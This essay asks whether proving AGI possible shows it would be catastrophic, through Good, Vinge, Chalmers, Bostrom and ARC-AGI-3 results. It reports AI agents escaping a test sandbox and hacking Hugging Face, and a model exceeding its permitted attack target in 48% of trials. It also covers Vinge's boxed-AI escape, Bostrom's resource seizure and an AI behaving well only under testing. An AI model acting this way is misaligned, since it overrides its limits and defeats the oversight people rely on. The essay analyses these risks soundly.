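# Does showing that artificial general intelligence is possible show that it would be catastrophic?

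## The two claims and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Several companies say they intend to build it, and people have argued since at least the 1960s about whether anyone can and what would follow. The debate involves two claims. The *feasibility claim* is that people can build AGI. The *consequence claim* is that building it would cause a catastrophe or some other drastic change in human life. People often treat a good argument for the feasibility claim as a good argument for the consequence claim too.

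The claim that artificial general intelligence is possible does not entail that it would be catastrophic. Similarly, if engineers show that they can dam a valley, it does not follow that the dam will burst and drown the town downstream. For that to happen, the reservoir has to hold enough water to reach the town, the wall has to give way, and the townspeople have to miss or ignore the warning signs. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, which the engineers' finding does not provide. The finding still matters, because the dam can burst only if it can be built.

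The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that people can already produce human-level intelligence reliably by having children. But this method is not obviously "extendible", meaning easy to improve so that it produces more intelligent minds, though he allows that genetic engineering might change that. So being able to make a mind as intelligent as a human's does not by itself give us the ability to make a more intelligent one, let alone lead to disaster.

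The consequence claim is conditional, so a person can accept it while thinking AGI is impossible. The overall probability that AGI causes a catastrophe is the probability that somebody builds AGI multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do. If someone puts these at 50% and 10%, figures chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic, the overall risk is 5%. If a working AGI appeared tomorrow, the first probability would rise to 100% and the overall risk to 10%. The probability of catastrophe given AGI would still be 10%, unless the new system also gave some evidence about how AGI behaves or what people do with it.

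### Why definitions of AGI differ

METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, compares the common definition with several others. A 1997 definition from work on international security requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and on that scale ChatGPT already counted as an emerging AGI. METR's own working definition is considerably more demanding, requiring AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

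Other definitions in the guide require an economic result, such as $100 billion in profits or growth of 10% a year in the world economy. If nothing counts as AGI until the world economy grows by 10% a year, then AGI would bring rapid economic change by definition. It also becomes much harder to prove that AGI is feasible, since the proof must include a forecast about the economy. Definitions based on cognitive tasks keep the question of whether AGI is possible separate from the question of what it would do.

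Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher writing in 2026, explains that the differences between the definitions have started to matter because AI's abilities are jagged, far ahead of people in some tasks and behind in others. If they had risen smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, one system would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Instead, some serious people have announced that AGI is here while others put it a decade or more away. Toner would rather drop the term and name the milestone that is supposed to set off each change. Fully automated AI research could start a runaway improvement in AI. AI as adaptable as humans could destroy jobs for good. AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips could dispense with people. A system might reach one of these milestones long before another, so we can't tell from the bare announcement that AGI has arrived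 which of the changes, if any, to expect.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the most capable humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Chalmers suggests that it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system can meet every definition of AGI above that is based on matching people and still fall far short of superintelligence.

### Three kinds of drastic change

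The consequence claim covers several outcomes that need different evidence. The mildest is rapid economic change, which could happen without any AI disobeying people. AGI could automate work in software, law, finance and drug discovery, but METR treats the effect on jobs and wages as contested because it depends on how fast firms adopt the technology, how fast its abilities advance, what barriers regulators impose, and whether demand for human labour holds up.

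Loss of human control is a separate issue. METR uses the phrase for AI systems that operate beyond human oversight, either because people gradually stop overseeing them or because the systems actively undermine oversight. Small cases have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing in an isolated software environment had gained internet access and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that it had realised this only afterwards. This loss of control was limited, and the people involved could recover from it.

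An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The loss must be permanent, so a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade would not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, classes both as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. Other cases are harder to classify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves argues that it should not count if Earth becomes uninhabitable while humans, or successors relevantly like them, live equally well on other planets. She thinks the extinction of life on Earth should count, even if some unrelated alien civilisation carries on elsewhere.

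Writers on AI often use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) show this on both sides of the debate in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The loose usage makes it easy to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A jump in productivity supports a forecast of economic upheaval but is little evidence about whether AI will escape control. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is evidence about control, but a prediction of extinction needs much more support. Extinction also doesn't require loss of control, because an AI could perfectly obey a person who wants to kill as many people as possible.

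### From "unquestionably" to explicit premises

In a much-quoted passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) went from defining an ultraintelligent machine to predicting its consequences in a few lines. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

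Good's "unquestionably" skips several steps. Good starts with a machine far ahead of people at everything and does not explain how to get there from a machine that is merely as good as people. A machine that could design better ones might not do so, and each generation might improve on the last by too little to keep the process going. Good was also less certain about what would explode than the wording suggests. In an earlier version, Good (1962) applied "unquestionably" to "an explosive development in science".

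Good also did not think the explosion had to be a disaster. His 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He called the machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that condition, which is the part that bears on whether the outcome is good or bad.

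Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, supplied some of the missing steps in the argument. If people can build a machine equal to a human, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one soon after. They will do so, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban only lets someone else get there first. Locking the machine up would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them advice that incidentally set it free. Building in strict rules would also fail, because a machine without them would be more capable and competition would favour it. Someone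 could deny any of these steps and still grant that AGI is possible. Even with all of them in place, Vinge described human extinction only as "one possibility".

Chalmers set out the route to superintelligence in numbered premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human; and if there is, there will soon be superintelligence. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention, so Vinge's step from "can" to "will" becomes an explicit condition. Chalmers supports the first premise with arguments from brain emulation and evolution, and the last with a version of Good's reasoning. The argument concludes that superintelligence will exist, but its premises don't imply that this would be good or bad. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases, an end to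 poverty and an end to the human race among the possible results.

The case for catastrophe proper came from Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book which, as Brundage (2015) describes it in a review, deals with the paths to superintelligence before it turns to the dangers. Bostrom combined three ideas:

- The first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it shape the future of life on Earth.
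- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the *orthogonality thesis*), so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would be kind or wise.
- Agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources (*instrumental convergence*).

His example is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would still have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats. Humans may be threats, and their bodies are made of atoms the machine could use.

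Bostrom concluded from this that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. He conceded "some loose ends", namely that its builders might keep it from gaining its decisive advantage, or might give it values that leave room for human ones. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) rewrote the argument as numbered steps, in which the first superintelligence "may" be able to shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike human ones, and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources. These hedged premises support the conclusion that it *could* have the power and the reason to cause human extinction, but they do not show that it would.

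### The linking premises

A *linking premise* is a further claim that someone has to add to the feasibility claim before the consequence claim follows. For the standard route to catastrophe there are four:

1. AI goes well beyond human level.
2. This gives it great power over the world.
3. Its goals conflict with ours.
4. Society fails to prevent or contain the harm.

Good and Chalmers argue mainly that AI would rise beyond human level. The power that superintelligence would bring is easy to overlook, but Betz's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), includes a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to control any resources on Earth, including humans. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence support the claim that its goals would conflict with ours, as does the difficulty of stating exactly what people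 want. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Testing the machine before release might not ensure containment because, Bostrom argues, an AI with hostile goals would have every reason to behave well during the tests.

The four premises are not independent. Containment becomes harder as AI gets further ahead of people, so someone who accepts the first two premises has less reason to reject the last. The premises also differ in how much they matter to each outcome. Rapid economic change requires none of them in this form, because human-level AI could cause it if the AI were cheap and enough firms used it.

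Some routes to catastrophe also require one or two fewer premises. When a person uses AI to make a weapon, the harmful goal is the person's, and the AI need not be superintelligent or have any goal that conflicts with its user's. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system designed to find therapeutic molecules to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than known ones. That system was not AGI, though making and using a weapon takes much more than designing a molecule.

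AGI systems could also gain power without superior intelligence. METR points out that systems running major corporate, military or government functions would have access to power and resources because people had handed over the work. If such a system were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers or users did not intend, it could do great damage with roughly human-level abilities. Even a good objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore does not rule out catastrophe by this route or through deliberate misuse. Every route still requires prevention and containment to fail, and the likelihood of that depends as much on institutions as on the machines.

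## What the arguments for the possibility of AGI prove

People use "possible" in at least three senses when they argue about AGI. A machine is *physically possible* if no law of nature rules it out. It is *practically feasible* if people could build it in a reasonable time and at a price they could afford. It is *demonstrated* if someone has built one that works. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor on the difference between the first two senses: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." A bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland, for example, is physically possible but not practically feasible, because nobody could pay for it.

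Most of the philosophical arguments for AGI make a good case for physical possibility and then need an extra premise to reach practical feasibility.

### Emulating a brain

To emulate a brain, as Chalmers uses the word, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His main argument for human-level AI has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
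2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulated brain would be an AI of human level.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. All the other organs of the body appear to be machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. The claim that a brain emulation would count as AI is nearly true by definition, since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces human behaviour.

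The argument depends mostly on the premise about our future abilities, which he supports in two ways. First, a computer can in principle simulate microphysical processes to any degree of accuracy, so it can emulate any machine by simulating its particles. Second, science has steadily improved our ability to understand and simulate biological machines, with no limit in sight. The first point establishes only physical possibility, because simulating a brain particle by particle might take more computing power than anyone could ever assemble. For practical feasibility, the argument relies on the record of scientific progress, which is much weaker evidence.

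Chalmers uses "before long" loosely, to mean within centuries. When critics objected that the brain might be too complex, he allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another century for any remaining structure, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He added that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science", and he did not estimate the cost.

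Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper lists which premise each commentator rejected. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield granted that replacing a brain neuron by neuron is logically conceivable, but thought the scenario meaningless in reality. Francis Heylighen, an AI researcher, argued that a brain cannot be separated from its environment. Chalmers replies that the environment could be simulated too, or the AI could be given a robot body, though he concedes that this may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. His reply defends the claim that AGI is physically possible, but makes it harder to show that AGI is feasible in practice.

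The argument also supports the possibility of a particular kind of AGI, an emulation that would behave roughly like the person whose brain it copied. It would presumably have that person's motives, and making the copy more accurate would not make it cleverer. An emulated librarian would be a human-level AI in Chalmers's sense, but very different from Bostrom's machine that takes over the world's resources to calculate pi. An emulated tyrant would be more worrying, but the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

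### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared building intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

The existence of human brains proves that matter can be arranged into a general intelligence. That people can build one is a separate claim, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two ways of arguing from the first claim to the second.

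One way to build AGI would be to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶, and even a century of growth at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. An engineer could skip many of the steps in evolution, such as developing the chemistry of cells or defences against parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could find no basis for choosing between these figures.

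The other way is to treat evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not very hard, so that engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. This assumes that engineers can solve any problem that evolution solved without great luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumption needs support from outside the argument, and that anyone sufficiently optimistic about engineers doesn't need to appeal to evolution.

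Both ways also assume that evolution did not need great luck to produce intelligence, and we can't infer this from its success on Earth. Even if intelligence like ours evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an *observation selection effect*, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result, however unlikely it was.

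How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 1/100), or 100/101. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, so it was a hundred times as likely as heads before you saw your room number. This cancels the 1 in 100 chance and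 leaves even odds.

The two approaches give very different results for evolution. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, our having evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, because every member of the group finds that evolution produced intelligence. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Someone who reasoned this way would bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made the opposite a trillion trillion times more probable. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong factual conclusion from almost no observation.

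Some evidence remains on either approach, because selection effects guarantee only that our own ancestors took the steps to intelligence. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory, visual communication and tool use. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food from a tube. So the evolution of fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was probably not a fluke. But nervous systems evolved only once, and no other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence.

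The timing of our evolution is also some evidence that it didn't depend on a long series of very unlikely steps. Earth would probably have stayed habitable for about another billion years, and if there had been many such steps, we would expect the last of them to have come closer to the end of that period. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence do so as early as Earth did. The same kind of model implies that at most one very unlikely step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

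Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives the evolutionary argument "perhaps moderate support". After reading their paper, Chalmers thought it best to make the argument secondary to the one from emulation. The evolutionary argument is evidence that AGI is feasible in practice, but it does not establish this.

### Could a machine think at all?

According to several well-known objections, the brain does something no computer can do. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that a human can see that this statement is true, so the human mind is not a formal system. The usual reply is that a human can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a mind. The physicist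 Roger Penrose (1994) argued that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) denied that human thinking consists of following rules for handling symbols.

Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but he replies that even if they succeed, an artificial intelligence doesn't have to be a computer. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, so in principle someone could build another that uses the same quantum processes. Dreyfus's view allows for a machine that works below the level of symbols, as a neural network does.

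These objections don't rule out the physical possibility of AGI, but they may rule out its practical feasibility. If Penrose were right, faster computers and better software would never be enough, and nobody knows how to build the device that would be needed instead. Dreyfus's objection is much weaker now than when he made it, because today's leading systems are neural networks.

The only ground for denying that AGI is physically possible is the view that non-physical processes help to control behaviour and that nobody could create or imitate them. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

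John Searle (1980) made a different kind of objection. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are perfect, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program would not understand anything either. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence, for his argument, purely in terms of behaviour, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

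Searle's objection is important to the question of whether an AGI would have a mind, but it seems to have very little bearing on whether an AGI could do harm. A program that finds a flaw in a bank's software can empty the accounts without understanding what money is.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that a computer could run. In an earlier reply to a related worry from the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, Chalmers said that an artificial process does not have to copy the natural one, as long as it also produces an intelligent system. Engineers, for example, built aeroplanes without a mathematical model of a bird.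 Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore stronger against emulation than against AGI in general. To rule out AGI, they need to show that only a faithful model of the nervous system could do what people do, and this becomes harder to believe with every cognitive task that a machine masters by other means.

The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller (2025) holds that AGI is an empty concept. If so, the claims that AGI is possible and that it would be catastrophic are both too unclear to be true or false. But the worry about catastrophe does not depend on the word. Chalmers accepts that there may be no single thing called intelligence and shows that the discussion can go on without it. He says people care about specific capacities, such as the ability to do science, create weapons or take over the world. One can ask whether a machine could have each of these and what would follow if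 it did. Mueller's objection counts against carrying conclusions from one meaning of AGI to another, but not against the possibility that a machine with some particular set of abilities would be dangerous.

### An attempted proof that learning is not enough

Van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that AGI is possible in principle. They dispute that it is feasible in practice, and claim to have proved mathematically that nobody can produce human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

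They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of every learning method, present or future. The data consist of situations, each paired with something a human might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program, no bigger than the available memory, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

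The proof works by contradiction. It uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which gives examples of inputs and outputs and guarantees that either some short program predicts the output perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which is true. An earlier theorem by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that the puzzle is *intractable*, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows unmanageably fast as the problem gets bigger. But if Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that a perfect predictor existed. Since this contradicts the puzzle's intractability, Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

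Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like in lax tests but behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because combining the pieces would have to be intractable too.

The proof has a gap, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the data describe human behaviour, but their formal proof allows the data to follow any pattern from which a computer can efficiently generate samples. This includes patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic code. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, and computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s.

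Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable patterns. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet". The proof works just as well, although neural networks learned years ago to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. It would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

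Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour may still contain patterns too hard for any method to learn. Proving that it does would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. The proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of real learning methods towards certain patterns, because those biases may happen to suit the task. Both sides agree that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

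Even if the proof were repaired, much of the consequence claim could still be true. The proof would show that machines can't learn to imitate people, but a machine doesn't have to resemble a person to write software, break into networks or design molecules better than people do. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without playing like a human.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

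A working AGI would prove that AGI is possible, and some people think one exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of 2023 were AGI. The newest candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The ARC Prize foundation tested the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

The benchmark consists of small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, and the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designed the games to measure how far AI falls short of that.

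ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test, and it affects what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's maker, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

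Similar features had already greatly improved an earlier model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Measuring how much one model improves on another requires the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet made the mismatched comparison itself, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one, which is still an enormous jump. But the higher score matters for feasibility, because people have also built the combination of a model and good memory software. For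 the claim about consequences, the combination to worry about is the one people actually use.

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also learned the unfamiliar games efficiently. It took fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI. The result does not directly refute van Rooij and colleagues, who were writing about imitating human behaviour in general, but it makes Astra hard to dismiss as a decoy.

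ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended, and the foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". TNW reports that OpenAI had concluded that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's refusal to say so is reasonable under its own definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. Astra might well qualify under a looser definition, just as ChatGPT already counted as an "emerging" AGI on Google DeepMind's scale.

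If the people who say that AGI has arrived are right, then AGI is possible and has not yet caused an existential catastrophe. This would be some evidence against the idea that AGI of this kind leads quickly and automatically to disaster. It would be weak evidence about slower disasters, because a dangerous technology can take years to cause its worst harm, and weaker still about more capable systems.

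It would also be a mistake to announce that AGI is here and then apply an old estimate of its danger. Suppose someone put the probability of catastrophe given AGI at 10% while thinking of a machine that could do any job a human can. If "AGI" now covers a system that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, the 10% was not an estimate for that system. That person would need a new estimate, which could be much lower. The old one still applies to the machine they had in mind, and whether anyone can build that machine is still an open question.

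### What a working system adds to a proof

Two very different systems would each prove that AGI is possible. A laboratory might emulate a single human brain on a computer the size of a warehouse, at a tenth of normal speed and at the cost of a small country's budget. Or a company might train a model that does the same tasks ten times faster than a person, for a few dollars an hour, and that anyone who obtains the file can copy and run. The emulation could hardly hurt anyone, but thousands of copies of the model could be at work within a week.

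Arguments that AGI is possible in principle rely on the premises that the brain is a machine and that evolution produced it. These premises imply nothing about how fast an AGI would run, what it would cost, how many copies there would be, what goals it would have or how much power people would give it. The premises that link possibility to catastrophe depend on these things. Good and Vinge had to make separate assumptions about them, and a better proof that AGI is possible would not have given those assumptions any more support.

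Once a system works, people can measure its cost and speed. ARC Prize reported that Astra's test run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, and that runs with the Provider Adapter harness finished around 3.7 times faster. Researchers can also study how a model behaves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none.

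That is a company's test of its own product, aimed at a failure the company already knew about. It does not show what Astra would do in a situation nobody thought to test, and Bostrom's worry that a hostile AI would behave well under examination applies to this test too. But the test does provide evidence about goals and control that no argument from the nature of the brain could have provided.

A philosophical proof that AGI is possible should not change how likely people think catastrophe would be if AGI were built, but examining a working system can raise or lower that estimate.

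## When a possible catastrophe is a reason to act

Someone who accepts that proving AGI possible reveals little about its dangers may still think that the mere possibility of catastrophe is a reason to act. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. But this reasoning can go badly wrong, because almost anything could lead to disaster in some way that nobody can rule out. Much of the philosophical work on this problem grew out of a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

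### How an "if" disappears

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised what he called the "if and then" syndrome. A writer suggests that people might develop some technology, then describes a consequence that demands attention now, and by the end of the sentence treats the technology as inevitable. One of his examples is research on ageing. It is fair to say that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether refusing to do so was a kind of murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely it is to succeed.

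Extrapolating a trend can also hide the "if". In 2002, completely paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop extrapolated from these figures that such patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the patients were getting better at controlling a device by concentrating, which was not a step towards sending thoughts to a machine.

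Nordmann found the same fault in Bostrom, who had written that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann took him to be arguing that because nobody could be sure either way, the two outcomes were equally likely. This seems uncharitable, since we can consider a possibility without thinking it as likely as not. AI has also advanced so much since 2007 that human-level AI is no longer a remote "if".

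However, the argument for catastrophe depends on several other uncertain premises, including the four linking premises, and rapid progress in AI makes it tempting to treat those as settled too. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 24%.

Nordmann thought people had approached global warming in a better order. They first satisfied themselves that the warming was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it down, rather than beginning with an ethics for life under water. He also thought ethical concern was scarce, and that people should not use it on incredible futures while real developments need attention. Armin Grunwald, who took part in the same debate, replied that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided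 that writers make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on. That seems a reasonable condition for AGI as well. We can study what a superintelligence might do without claiming to predict that there will be one.

### Testing an argument from possibility

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined what he called *mere possibility arguments* in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005). In the negative version, A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so we should not do A.

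Hansson thinks that some of these arguments are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously put the pistol down, because he gives up only a joke by doing so. The argument is much less persuasive when someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ, on the grounds that they might turn out years later to be toxic. The devices might also cure people better than existing treatments do, and stopping the research would give up that possible benefit.

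Anyone can produce an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. For example, almost any action might start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. Hansson proposes two tests to deal with this problem.

The *test of alternative effects* is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. AGI might cause human extinction, but it might also prevent it, for example by stopping a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Good had something like this in mind when he wrote that our survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. If we knew only that both outcomes were possible, that would give us no reason to build AGI or to refuse.

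To break the tie, we need a reason to think that one outcome is more plausible or matters more. The linking premises are meant to show that catastrophe is more plausible. Another reply is that extinction is permanent, whereas people who postpone AGI can still build it later. This is a good reason to wait, unless the pandemic happens before they build it.

The *test of alternative causes* checks whether the bad effect would be just as plausible without the technology. Some critics worried that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson answers that any useful new technology might do this, so it is no reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular. The same answer applies to a general worry that AGI will increase inequality, unless someone can explain why AGI would be worse than other inventions. It does not apply to the worry that machines will outwit the people meant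 to control them, because only very capable machines could do that.

Hansson meant these tests for cases where nobody can say how probable the effects are. Once there is evidence that one effect is more likely than its opposite, the decision should be based on that evidence.

### Who has to prove what

In 2012 Hubert Dreyfus revived a criticism that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made of AI researchers in the 1960s. Bar-Hillel accused them of the *first-step fallacy*, treating early success as a sign that the rest will follow. Someone who has climbed a hill should not expect to reach the sky by continuing to climb. Dreyfus concluded that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI, a judgement that now looks wrong.

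The fallacy is still easy to commit, especially about AGI's consequences. The AI agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face took a first step towards escaping human control. Ruling the world would take many more steps, and people would have many chances to intervene. Sceptics make the opposite mistake if they infer from one contained escape that people will contain all the others.

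Completing a first step toward catastrophe is still some evidence of danger. An AI that could not break into one company's computers could hardly seize control of everyone's, so a successful break-in removes one reason to think a takeover won't happen, but it leaves the reasons that depend on later steps.

David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the further claim that it will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it becomes superintelligent. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low *prior probability*, or is implausible before we look at the particular evidence for it. He argues that its supporters need many excellent reasons to make it credible, and that we should think it unlikely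 until they produce them. In his view, they can't meet this standard just by showing that the growth is physically possible, that our evidence doesn't exclude it, or that a few considerations point towards it.

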